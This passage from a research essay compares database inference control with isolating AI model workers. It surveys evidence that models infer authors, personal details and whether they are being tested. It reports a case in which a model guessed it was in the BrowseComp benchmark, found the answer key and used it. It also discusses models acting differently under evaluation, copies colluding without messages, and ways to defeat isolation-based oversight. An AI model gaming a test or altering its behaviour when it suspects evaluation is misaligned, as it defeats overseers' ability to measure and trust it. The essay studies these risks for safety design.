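The method also detects other descriptions of the same records. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a user could avoid the limit by asking for Division A, so the system has to protect that group too. It finds such overlaps by comparing queries with the sensitive group, which becomes difficult when queries are complex. The proposal therefore covers only databases with one table, and queries that select records by exact values, such as "building = 1 and major = acoustics". Its designers expected that they could extend it, but as proposed it could not handle a query that joined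 Acme's employees to their projects, or a query for salaries above a certain figure.

A refusal under this method can also reveal information. If the user in the example has seen 295 records and the system refuses the next query, the user learns that the query matches at least six sensitive records they have not seen.

### Looking for deductions in the history

Counting the records a user retrieves can stop someone from collecting a telephone book, but it can't detect a deduction from two records. Yip (1998), in *A Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, built a system at the University of California, Davis, to detect such deductions. It stores every user's queries and applies six rules to determine whether the combined answers reveal something the user may not read. The rules check, among other things, whether two answers overlap, whether one contains the other, and whether a description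 fits only one record. The system can detect trackers, which a search of the database's design would miss.

Keeping a history of what each user has read can also leave more data open than a label does. If a designer hides individual salaries by classifying the pay scale as High, Low users can't look up what any job pays. Yip points out that reading the scale alone is harmless. A system with a history can let a user read either the pay scale or the list of employees' jobs, and flag a problem only when that user has read enough of both to work out someone's salary.

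This flexibility takes a lot of computing, because the system has to store all the queries and compare them. Yip tested the prototype and found that its speed depended on the size of the database, how often values repeated, how many columns and conditions each query had, and how many records it returned. He concluded that the system would be practical for some realistic databases, such as those with many columns, but acknowledged that it could be inefficient.

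The experiments also give quantity limits some support. How much a user could infer correlated strongly with the fraction of the database the user had read and with how much the answers overlapped. A limit on the number of records may therefore reduce how many deductions are possible, even if the limit has no logical connection with the secret. But a correlation across many queries doesn't show that a limit will protect a secret that depends on only two records, such as an employee's job and the salary that goes with it.

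### How users get around a history

To catch users who are collecting information, many organisations have a security officer review a log afterwards for unusual activity. Ashby and colleagues warn that a determined user can avoid detection by working slowly. Someone who looks up three telephone numbers each working day won't stand out, but will have 1,000 numbers in about sixteen months.

An automatic count can catch this user only if it goes back far enough. Suppose the limit is 300 records and the system deletes each entry in its history after 90 days. A user can read 300 records on the first day, wait until the entries expire, and read another 300. Repeating this gives the user all 1,000 records after 270 days. Keeping the history forever would prevent this, but an honest clerk may need to read more than 300 records over a ten-year career, so the limit would eventually block the most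 experienced staff from records they need for their work.

Keeping a separate history for each user doesn't protect against collusion, which Ashby and colleagues describe as a difficult threat that auditing doesn't address. If two users each read a different 300 records and pool them, both still appear to be within the limit. The system could count all its users together, but if 50 employees shared the allowance of 300 equally, each could read only six records that nobody else had read. One employee could also use up the whole allowance. Counting by department would be less restrictive, but would fail if users in different departments colluded.

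A history also covers only what its own database has disclosed, not what a user learned from an old printed directory, a second database with some of the same records, or a previous job. A user who already has 200 telephone numbers from a directory can read 300 others and have 500, but the history will show only 300. For the troop list, outside information could be more useful than the records, because a reader needs to know what each type of unit can do.

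### The Chinese Wall rule

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall rule, which uses a user's history for a different purpose. It applies to financial firms that advise competing companies. An analyst with inside knowledge of one company may not advise its competitors, but may still advise companies in other industries and use general market information.

Suppose a firm has two banks and an oil company as clients. A new analyst may open any of the three files. Once the analyst has read the first bank's file, they can no longer open the second bank's, but they can still open the oil company's. A colleague who starts with the second bank's file cannot then open the first bank's. Neither has a higher clearance, and their access differs only because of which file they read first.

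The firm wants to prevent a conflict of interest, in which an analyst uses one client's secrets to advise its rival. People sometimes call this an aggregation problem because it concerns what one person may read in combination. Ashby and colleagues disagree, because the rule does not treat the two banks' files as more secret together than apart. They compare the rule to a system of compartments in which each person may enter only one, and chooses it by opening the first file.

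The Chinese Wall rule is also easier to enforce than a limit on quantity. Nobody has to set a threshold, because reading one company's confidential file blocks access to its competitor's. The system only has to record which company the analyst chose in each industry, not work out what the files reveal together. The rule still can't stop the two analysts from telling each other what they have read.

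## How does a model worker resemble a database user, and where does the comparison fail?

A database user and a model worker each see only the part of a larger whole that a designer has chosen for them. But designers divide AI tasks for several reasons, and only some of their designs require that the worker not learn about the rest.

### Designs that rely on ignorance

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the most explicit argument for keeping workers ignorant in *universality and security amplification*. He imagines a group of workers that answers a hard query by repeatedly splitting it into simpler ones. Each worker normally cooperates with whoever it works for, but Christiano worries about an "attack", a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more copies of the same worker doesn't help, because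 the same attack will work on all of them. He therefore wants to split the input so finely that no worker reads enough of it to encounter the attack.

For this to work, splitting has to produce simpler queries. Christiano calls a query simple if it would often come up in a certain random process. Half the time, the process picks some larger query and then takes one of the N sub-queries that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces query Q, and a sub-query Q′ could have come from any of the larger queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

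µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The question "when did this happen?" could come from many larger queries, or parents, such as whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. By the formula, a sub-query is simpler than its parent as long as that parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all possible parents. With 16 sub-queries per query, that is 1 in 32, so each sub-query has to leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. The argument therefore works only if nobody could guess the parent from the sub-query with much confidence. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity, so the 5 bits are only an illustration.

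The simplest queries also have to be safe. One person who writes a test query every 30 seconds can produce about 200,000 a year, so Christiano thinks a team could check 10⁸ random queries for attacks. He would feel fairly safe with a set of that size and fairly unsafe with one of 10³⁰. A set of 10⁸ is small, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives that many two-word phrases. People who discuss the proposal call it low-bandwidth oversight because each worker sees so little information.

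Protecting the workers from attacks would not guarantee that the group behaves well. In Christiano's example, one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour is best according to that answer. Each step looks innocent, but together the workers optimise for an imperfect description of the user's values, and neither is in a position to object.

Other designs limit what each component knows to prevent collusion. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues for many AI services that each perform a bounded task, instead of one general agent. Some services could propose answers while others look for faults in them, but this fails if proposers and critics cooperate to deceive people. Drexler lists conditions that make such cooperation harder, including large numbers of systems, different knowledge and roles, no memory between decisions, and no shared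 knowledge of the wider situation. He points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages.

Drexler argues in a footnote that a system capable of inferring a great deal about the world from very little would also infer that it faced critics with different knowledge and opposing roles, and would conclude that deception was too risky. His design therefore doesn't rely on ignorance alone, and could survive some reconstruction of the hidden context if the critics really do differ in these ways.

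*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) uses isolation to make a model's stated reasoning better reflect how it reached its answer. If a prompt pushes a model toward a particular answer, the model may write a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the prompt's influence. In factored decomposition, the model splits a question into sub-questions and answers each in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. When a call doesn't reveal which final answer the prompt favours, the model has less opportunity to argue for it.

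They compared this isolated version with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and with a version that writes and answers its sub-questions in a single context. On biased prompts, the isolated version gave the most faithful reasoning. The single-context version looked less faithful than ordinary reasoning on those prompts, although tests that altered the reasoning suggested it was more faithful. The benefit on biased prompts probably came from isolation, because splitting the question was not enough to produce it. However, the model that writes the sub-questions still reads the original prompt, so it could pass on the bias through its wording.

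### Designs that isolate for other reasons

In its work on "factored cognition", the research organisation Ought studied whether a group of people can do complex intellectual work if each of them sees very little of it. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were very likely true or very likely false. They backed each claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

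With the most favourable cutoffs, which the researchers chose afterwards, this method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Performance depended heavily on the cutoffs because the judges often disagreed. Ought isolated the judges to find out whether people could check long arguments in small pieces, including arguments from experts in fields the judges didn't know. A judge who guessed which film a claim was about would have spoiled the measurement but would not have endangered anything.

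Many current agent systems also isolate their workers. A lead agent writes instructions for a subagent, which starts with a fresh context (it sees none of the lead agent's conversation) and returns a result. The usual reasons are that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, irrelevant text can distract it, and several subagents can work at the same time. In these systems, a subagent does no harm by working out what the whole project is, and the lead agent often tells it so that it does better work. A designer who later counts on fresh contexts to keep subagents ignorant is relying on a property the builders may never have tried to provide.

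### Matching the parts

The parts of a divided task correspond to those of a multilevel database as follows:

| Multilevel database | Divided AI task |
|---|---|
| Low user | Model worker |
| High fact | Hidden context |
| Query and its answer | Sub-question and the material that comes with it |
| Query history | The worker's context and any stored memory |
| Colluding users | Workers that exchange messages or files |
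| Outside knowledge | What the model learned in training |

Isolation, like access control, can't limit what someone concludes from material they're allowed to see. If Acme gave one worker the staff list and the travel log and told it to check the spelling of the names, the worker would have enough information to work out who sponsors project P12.

### Where a worker is easier to isolate

A database user chooses the queries. Tracker attacks depend on that choice, and so did the clerk who found a department's hidden spending by submitting one test entry after another. A worker without tools gets a single input that someone else chose, so it can't request the total it would need to work out a hidden figure by subtraction.

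With tools, however, a worker can choose its own inputs. It can search the company's files, browse the web or ask the lead agent a question, and use each answer to decide what to look for next. Even a simple reading tool can have this effect. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a prototype called Mosaic, which divides up questions using pointers. A pointer stands for a piece of text, so one worker can hand it to another without reading the text. Whether a worker stays ignorant of the text depends on which pointers it may open.

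A fresh context also removes the worker's history, whereas a database designer had no way to make a user forget. A user who can look up three telephone numbers a day can eventually collect the whole telephone book, but a worker that starts afresh each time never has more than three numbers.

Two employees can exchange secrets on paper, but model workers can communicate only through channels the system controls, such as messages, shared files or stored memory. Designers can inspect these channels or remove some of them, but at least one must remain so that someone can combine the results. If another model worker combines them, it sees more of the task than any of the others. Answers can also carry context from one worker to the next. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that their model often began with a sub-question about the general topic and sometimes used the answer in later sub-questions.

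Finally, a designer can test a worker in ways that a security officer could not test an employee. The designer can give a copy of the model the same input a thousand times, ask it what the larger task is, and discard the copy.

### Where a worker is harder to isolate

A model worker knows a great deal beyond what it is shown. In Ought's experiment, judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly whether it was true for 20 of the 51 claims, which is no better than chance. This in effect tested whether people could reconstruct the reviews, and they could infer little about them from the claims alone. A language model might do better, since it has probably read many of Ebert's reviews and could recognise the film from a distinctive claim.

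Drexler's statement that absent information stays absent applies to information missing from a system's inputs "in both training and use". His example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without language. Present-day language models, however, are trained on Wikipedia. The context a designer can still withhold is mostly specific to the task, such as who sent a document and why, and the model has already learned a lot in training about who sends such documents and for what reasons.

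Elsewhere in the report, Drexler argues that translation systems can safely have the broad knowledge they need of sport, law and human motives, because training focuses them on a narrow task. Unlike isolation, this protection depends on what the system does with its knowledge. He adds that strong pressure to perform well and efficiently tends to eliminate effort that doesn't serve the task, which may discourage a model from speculating about its employer for no reason. But guessing the purpose of a request often helps a model answer it well. A translator that recognises a text as a contract will choose better words, so training can reward the inference that isolation is meant to prevent.

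Workers are also often copies of one model. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that help systems collude. Two copies with fresh contexts share no memory, but they have the same knowledge and tend to interpret a clue the same way. They may therefore reach the same conclusion and act on it the same way without exchanging a message, whereas most database users who wanted to collude had to find each other first.

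Another difficulty is that designers seldom list the hidden context. A security officer using AERIE, the tool that searched backward from secrets, had to supply a list of those secrets. In a divided task, the hidden context might be the client's name, the industry, the purpose of the work, or whether anyone will use the result. Nobody has labelled these, and one may reveal another. Without a list, a designer can't search for routes to the secrets or say whether a test has covered them all.

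The most important difference is that a worker's inference can defeat the purpose of isolation without being certain. The harm in a database leak comes from what the user learns, so a wrong guess reveals nothing. Isolating a worker is usually meant to affect how it behaves, and a suspicion can change that. A worker that thinks its sub-question is probably part of a fraud may refuse it or answer it badly without knowing who is committing the fraud, and it may do so even if the suspicion is false.

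### Three clues to one of 1,024 tasks

Suppose a company's system handles 1,024 equally likely tasks and divides each one into sub-questions. Each sub-question fits one task in 16. Before reading anything, a worker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing its task.

| Sub-questions seen | Tasks that still fit | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |

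If the clues are independent, a third sub-question will usually identify the task. It always fits the true task and has a 15/16 chance of ruling out each of the other three, so it rules out all three (15/16)³ ≈ 82 percent of the time. Including the cases where two or more tasks remain and the worker has to choose between them, its guess will be right about 91 percent of the time.

Three workers with fresh contexts would each be left with 64 candidates, while one worker that remembered all three sub-questions would usually have the answer. The fresh contexts also meet Christiano's condition, which allows no parent more than 1/32 of the probability if each task splits into 16 sub-questions. After one sub-question, each candidate has a probability of 1/64, which is within that limit. A second sub-question in the same context raises it to 1/4, far above the limit.

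Real clues are rarely independent. If all three sub-questions are about underwater acoustics, they may all fit the same 64 tasks, in which case the second and third add nothing. But two sub-questions can reveal more than independent clues would. One might fit the 64 tasks for a certain client and the other the 64 tasks involving a certain engineer, with only one task in both groups. Whoever divides the task therefore can't set a safe number of sub-questions per worker without knowing how the clues overlap. Officials faced the same difficulty in deciding how many entries of a classified list a Low user could read.

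Real tasks are also not equally likely. If one task makes up half of the company's work, a worker that always guesses it will be right half the time without reading anything. If the worker then sees a sub-question that fits this task and a sixteenth of the others, the probability that the guess is right rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/16), or about 94 percent. A correct guess therefore counts as reconstruction only to the extent that it beats the base rate, though a guess based on the base rate alone can still change what the worker does.

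The exact task might not matter to the worker. Suppose the model would refuse 32 of the 1,024 tasks, and all 32 deal with the same subject. A sub-question about that subject could fit those 32 tasks and 32 harmless ones. The worker would still have little chance of picking the right task out of 64, but the probability that it is helping with something it would refuse would have risen from about 3 percent to 50 percent.

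### What a worker of limited ability can use

These figures assume that the worker recognises every clue. Denning and Morgenstern's INFER measure had the same weakness with encrypted messages. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) starts from the example of encrypted messages and proposes measuring only the information that a particular kind of observer could use.

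The observer's ability is represented by a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to carry out. Each rule takes an input X, such as a sub-question, and assigns a probability to every possible value of the unknown Y, such as the task. A rule that assigns probability p to the correct value receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can achieve without it. The usable information is the difference:

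I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose a sub-question contains the part number of a sonar component that appears in 64 of the 1,024 tasks. Without the sub-question, a worker's best option is to assign a probability of 1/1,024 to each task, for a penalty of 10 bits. If the worker doesn't recognise the part number, its penalty stays at 10 bits, so the sub-question gives it no usable information. A worker with knowledge of the manufacturer's catalogue assigns 1/64 to each of the 64 tasks. This lowers its penalty to 6 bits, so the sub-question gives it 4 bits of usable information.

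*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that if V includes every possible rule, usable information becomes ordinary information, which assumes an observer of unlimited ability. The paper also defines a version for a single case, which compares the probability that the model assigns to the correct value with and without the input. This version is useful because the average can be low even when one sub-question names the client. The single-case score can also be negative when an input misleads the model by making the correct value seem less likely, as a cover story is meant to do.

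*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the information usable from X to Y can differ from the information usable from Y to X. A designer who knows the task can easily see why the task needs a certain part, but working back from the part to the task may be much harder. The paper also describes a conditional version of the measure, which captures what an input adds for someone who already has another input. In the example, this would show how much a second sub-question reveals to a worker that has seen the first.

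### Isolation that lasts and isolation that expires

The concept of usable information distinguishes two kinds of isolation that look identical in tests on a weak model. One kind holds however capable the worker is, because the worker's input is independent of its hidden context. Suppose all 1,024 tasks require a list of next year's public holidays, and the program always asks for it in the same words. The request is equally likely under every task, so even a perfect reasoner could learn nothing about the task from it, and usable information is 0 for every V. Drexler's claim that his limits apply to systems of any intelligence is correct for inputs like this.

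Independence from the task is a strict requirement. It applies to a sub-question's wording, length, attached files and even choice of tools, and most useful sub-questions depend on the task somehow. Independence can also disappear when workers share what they have. Suppose a program numbers the tasks from 0 to 1,023, adds a random number from the same range to the task number, and subtracts 1,024 if the sum is 1,024 or more. One worker sees the random number and another sees the result. Each number alone is independent of the task, but anyone who has both can recover the task by subtraction.

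A designer can also settle for limiting the total information a sub-question reveals. If 64 tasks are equally likely given the sub-question's text, no worker can guess the right one more than 1 time in 64 from that text alone. This bound doesn't depend on the worker's ability either, although 4 bits may be enough to change its behaviour.

The other kind of isolation lasts only while the worker is too weak to make the inference. The part number in the earlier example reveals nothing until the company switches to a model that knows the catalogue. Giving the same model more reasoning time or a search tool could have the same effect, because each lets it carry out more rules.

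Another worker's help can also make a clue usable. In ordinary information theory, processing a message never adds information about what the message describes. But it can increase the usable information, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* gives decryption as an example. If one worker looks up the part number and writes "sonar housing" in its answer, the next worker that reads the answer can use a clue it could not have recognised by itself. Testing each worker separately would miss this.

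A designer can estimate usable information by giving a model sub-questions from known tasks and recording the probability it assigns to the correct task. If the test is badly worded, the model predicts less accurately than it could, so the designer overestimates the remaining uncertainty and underestimates the leak. A result of 0 bits for one model also does not rule out a leak to another.

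## How much can a current model infer from text that does not state it?

Researchers have tested whether models can infer personal details about a text's writer, the writer's name, and whether the text comes from a test of the model. Recognising a test is the closest of these to reconstructing the context hidden from a model worker, because the model must work out why someone wants an answer. In most of the experiments, researchers ask the model for the hidden fact directly, so the scores measure what it can infer on request, which may be more than it infers while doing something else.

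### Personal details in forum comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a study that later work still uses as its reference point, opens with an online comment about an intersection on the writer's commute. The writer complains of always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, can infer that the writer probably lives in Melbourne, where this unusual way of turning is common.

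"Beyond Memorization" tested language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. Where the comments gave enough evidence, human labellers recorded the writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Each model then received all of one person's comments and made three guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the 1,066 labels that the labellers were reasonably sure of, and its three guesses included the right answer 95.2 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8 percent, and least accurate on income, at 62.5 percent.

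The labels are also inferences, because the researchers worked them out from the comments without asking the writers. Unlike GPT-4, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases. When two labellers were both reasonably sure of an attribute, they agreed in 222 of 246 cases, or about 90 percent. GPT-4's accuracy against the labels was not far below that rate.

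About a quarter of the labels had the lowest difficulty rating, which covers comments that nearly state the answer. To test what a model can infer without such statements, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out names, places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to 55 percent. It could still use local slang and other details that the tool left in.

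A model worker usually has less information than a whole profile contains. Staab and colleagues also made 525 short exchanges, each a question and one reply from an invented person, and tested whether a model could infer one attribute from each. GPT-4 inferred 73.7 percent of the attributes correctly. Its accuracy was 94.7 percent at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 64.7 percent at the hardest.

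When an attribute has only a few common values, a model can score well partly by guessing the most common one. A separate test on Twitter posts largely avoids this problem because it used equal numbers of men and women. Given 100 tweets by one person, GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's sex in 1,715 of 1,900 cases, or 90 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The best specially trained program in a 2018 competition with similar data scored 82 percent.

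GPT-4 could also infer personal details from a few database fields. The researchers gave it census records and asked it, for example, to infer a person's income from their area, occupation, marital status, sex and citizenship. It clearly did better than always guessing the most common answer. For income, place of birth and sex, it came close to a program trained on about 100,000 similar records. A model may therefore already have learned statistical links like the one between cars and salaries in Lipton and Wong's personnel file.

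The original team kept the Reddit profiles private, so nobody else can run newer models on them. *SPARC* (2026) describes the public substitute, SynthPAI, which contains over 7,800 comments by invented people. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tested methods on 700 attributes of 269 SynthPAI users, but ran them all on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to keep the comparison fair. No frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on either test.

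### Naming the author

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to guess the author of 125 words from an unpublished political column. The model named her, although she was logged out and using a private browser window, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper adds that it also identified her from her high school writing and from writing in genres she had never published in.

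Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this ability on a large scale. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name. The model had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 produced these results:

| Text | Correct author named |
|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 55% |
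| Reviews for *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Research preprints (at least one author) | 46% |
| Comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year | 69% |
| Stories by authors with over a million ratings on Goodreads | 15 of 15 |

With no list to choose from, a random guess would almost never be correct. But the prompt required a best answer even when the model was unsure, so the model also gave many wrong names. Its stated confidence helps separate correct guesses from wrong ones. When it reported 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time.

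The model could not have memorised these texts, because the conference reviews were never public and the others appeared after its training data ended. To identify an author, though, it needed to have seen other writing by that person. Claude Opus 5.5 rated its familiarity with each author, given only the name. It correctly attributed 92 percent of the stories by authors it rated as very familiar, 20 percent of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of the 91 by unfamiliar authors.

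If Acme's engineer Lind has never published anything, a model probably can't name Lind from a memo, though it might name a client who writes a popular blog. It might still infer Lind's country or profession, since that doesn't require any earlier writing by Lind.

Studies that let a model decline to answer report precision, the share of its answers that are right, and recall, the share of all the people in the test that it correctly identifies. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the activity of 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, for a recall of 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their real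 identities, so they were probably easier to find than users who try to stay anonymous.

The same team also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research and misidentified 2. It refused or abstained for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not confirm all of them.

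Another test did the matching without web search. Given a LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With a confidence threshold that kept precision at 99 percent, it found 45.1 percent of the 987 people, while an older statistical method found 0.1 percent. Recall fell only gradually as candidates were added. At 90 percent precision, it went from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000. A designer therefore can't assume that a worker will fail to identify its task just because there are thousands of possibilities. However, the system had whole profiles to compare, and every person in the test had a match to find.

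### Recognising a test

Developers run safety tests to predict how a model will behave in real use. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and usually measure it by showing a model transcripts and asking which ones come from tests.

The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's best result as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

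Li and colleagues built a newer test with 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. For each of 12 models, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a sample of the transcripts. One question was whether the requester seems to have a genuine need for the output. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's error rate depends on the threshold it uses to call a conversation a test, so an AUROC alone doesn't give one. As a rough illustration, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 might flag 80 percent of tests and 20 percent of real conversations. If half of all conversations are tests, four out of five flags are right. If only 1 in 100 is a test, about 4 percent of flags are right, so a worker could often suspect a test and nearly always be wrong when it does.

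The models are partly detecting writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations with each of the six, and every model rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, although it has nothing to do with whether a conversation is a test.

What a model infers also depends on what the researchers ask it. GPT-5.4 usually recognised that transcripts from a coding benchmark and a workplace-task benchmark came from a test. When the researchers asked about the motivation behind the same transcripts, it almost always answered that someone wanted a practical task done. A worker could likewise be right about where its sub-question came from but wrong about why it was asked.

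*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a model's ability to tell tests from real use is just recognition of format. Of 37 open-weight models, 24 beat chance on 500 chat transcripts from Needham's collection. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The best score fell to 0.622 on a second set of 5,733 prompts, in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance, because it had mostly been detecting the format of a benchmark.

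Format may also contribute to the frontier models' scores. In Li and colleagues' collection, the tests are mostly short questions and answers, while coding sessions make up a larger share of real use. A program that divides a task among workers may produce short, self-contained questions like those in a benchmark, so a worker could misclassify real work as a test.

### Do more capable models infer more?

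The clearest evidence comes from another part of Desai and colleagues' study, in which 72 models judged the same 860 documents. For each document, a model had to decide who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas, a person or an AI in each case. Random answers would get both right 25 percent of the time. GPT-4o (2024) got both right 27 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 59 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) 91 percent. Across the 61 models with a score on a standard index of general ability, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94.

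False alarms were rare. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged the prose of only one of 9,687 English documents written by people. Many of the documents were public, so the models could have seen them in training. But accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training data ended was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the older fiction.

This kind of inference applies to model workers because another model often writes their instructions. A frontier worker could probably tell that no person had written a long set of instructions. A short sub-question would give it less evidence than these documents, which averaged 751 words.

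The other fixed tests show the same trend less strongly. On the Reddit profiles, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51 percent of the attributes right, the largest 66 percent, and GPT-4 85.5 percent. In Li and colleagues' study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised tests better than that company's older ones. Size mattered less among Nayan and colleagues' smaller models, where a tenfold increase added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17.

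Giving a model more time to reason can also help. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 8 percent of the Reddit users it rated slightly familiar at low reasoning effort, and 38 percent at the maximum. For users it rated very familiar, the extra effort raised accuracy only from 88 to 89 percent. A designer who tests a worker at low effort could therefore miss inferences that depend on weakly memorised information. However, Nayan and colleagues found no reliable benefit from reasoning when models tried to recognise tests.

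A newer model may also score lower if its developer has changed how it responds to such requests. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) repeated Piper's experiment. He describes himself as a very minor internet presence, but Claude Opus 4.7 usually named him from his writing. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, he reports that Opus 4.8 refused more often and that its guesses were always wrong. Other people got mixed results. For one commenter, Opus 4.8 failed on a text that Opus 4.7 had recognised, but identified the commenter from a different text. These informal trials can't show whether the newer model had lost the ability or had learned not to use it.

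### What models infer without being asked

The prompts in these experiments encourage models to guess. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints an adapted version of Staab and colleagues' prompt, which gives the model the role of an expert investigator and invites it to play a guessing game. A worker answering a sub-question gets no such encouragement.

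Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises the further problem that a model that correctly identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it while answering the original prompt.

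One alternative is to read the reasoning that a model writes before answering and count how often it mentions being in a test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming (covertly working against its instructions). They also report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation from Anthropic's card for the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

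These rates come from different tests, so they don't show that awareness has fallen. They are also a lower bound on awareness, because they count only what a model writes down. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but they may notice tests more often than that.

The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before modern language models. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than when they simply repeated the prompt. An inspector who removed dates because the model had mentioned them would therefore have done very little to change its verdicts.

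Researchers who can see a model's internal activity can look for signs of recognition without asking the model. Nayan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read these signals. The classifiers still distinguished tests from real use almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98) after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. But the model may not use a signal that a classifier can find. To check this, the researchers strengthened or weakened the signal, which changed behaviour on three tasks, while random changes did not. Most of this work used small models.

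Models can also respond to who they think is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. These models can also report less confidence about their own behaviour. This can happen without anyone asking the model who the user is. However, agent software often includes the user's email address in the model's input, so the model doesn't always need to infer the name. The effects vary by model and by user.

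*The Evaluation Differential* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering a question from BrowseComp, a public benchmark that requires difficult web searches. The model guessed that it was in an evaluation, named BrowseComp as the likely source, found the answer key and used it. The case shows that a model can make a specific inference without being prompted to and act on it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The model also had tools, and the benchmark was public enough for a model to be able to name it.

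### Naming the parent task

No published experiment appears to have given a worker one sub-question and asked it to name the parent task. Existing systems would make this easy to test. In *Hermes* (2026), a lead agent delegates work to subagents that never see the original problem. *AIPO* (2026) instructs its worker not to "speculate about the broader reasoning context" or try to solve the parent task. That rule may keep a guess out of the worker's answer, but it also reveals to the worker that there is a parent task.

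The results on authors suggest that a worker would infer the most when its task resembles something it saw in training. A sub-question from a famous mathematics problem might be enough to identify the problem. A request for the boiling point of a solvent used in a private project might reveal almost nothing about the client, though it could suggest that the project involves chemistry. Recognizing a test is much easier because there are only two possible answers.

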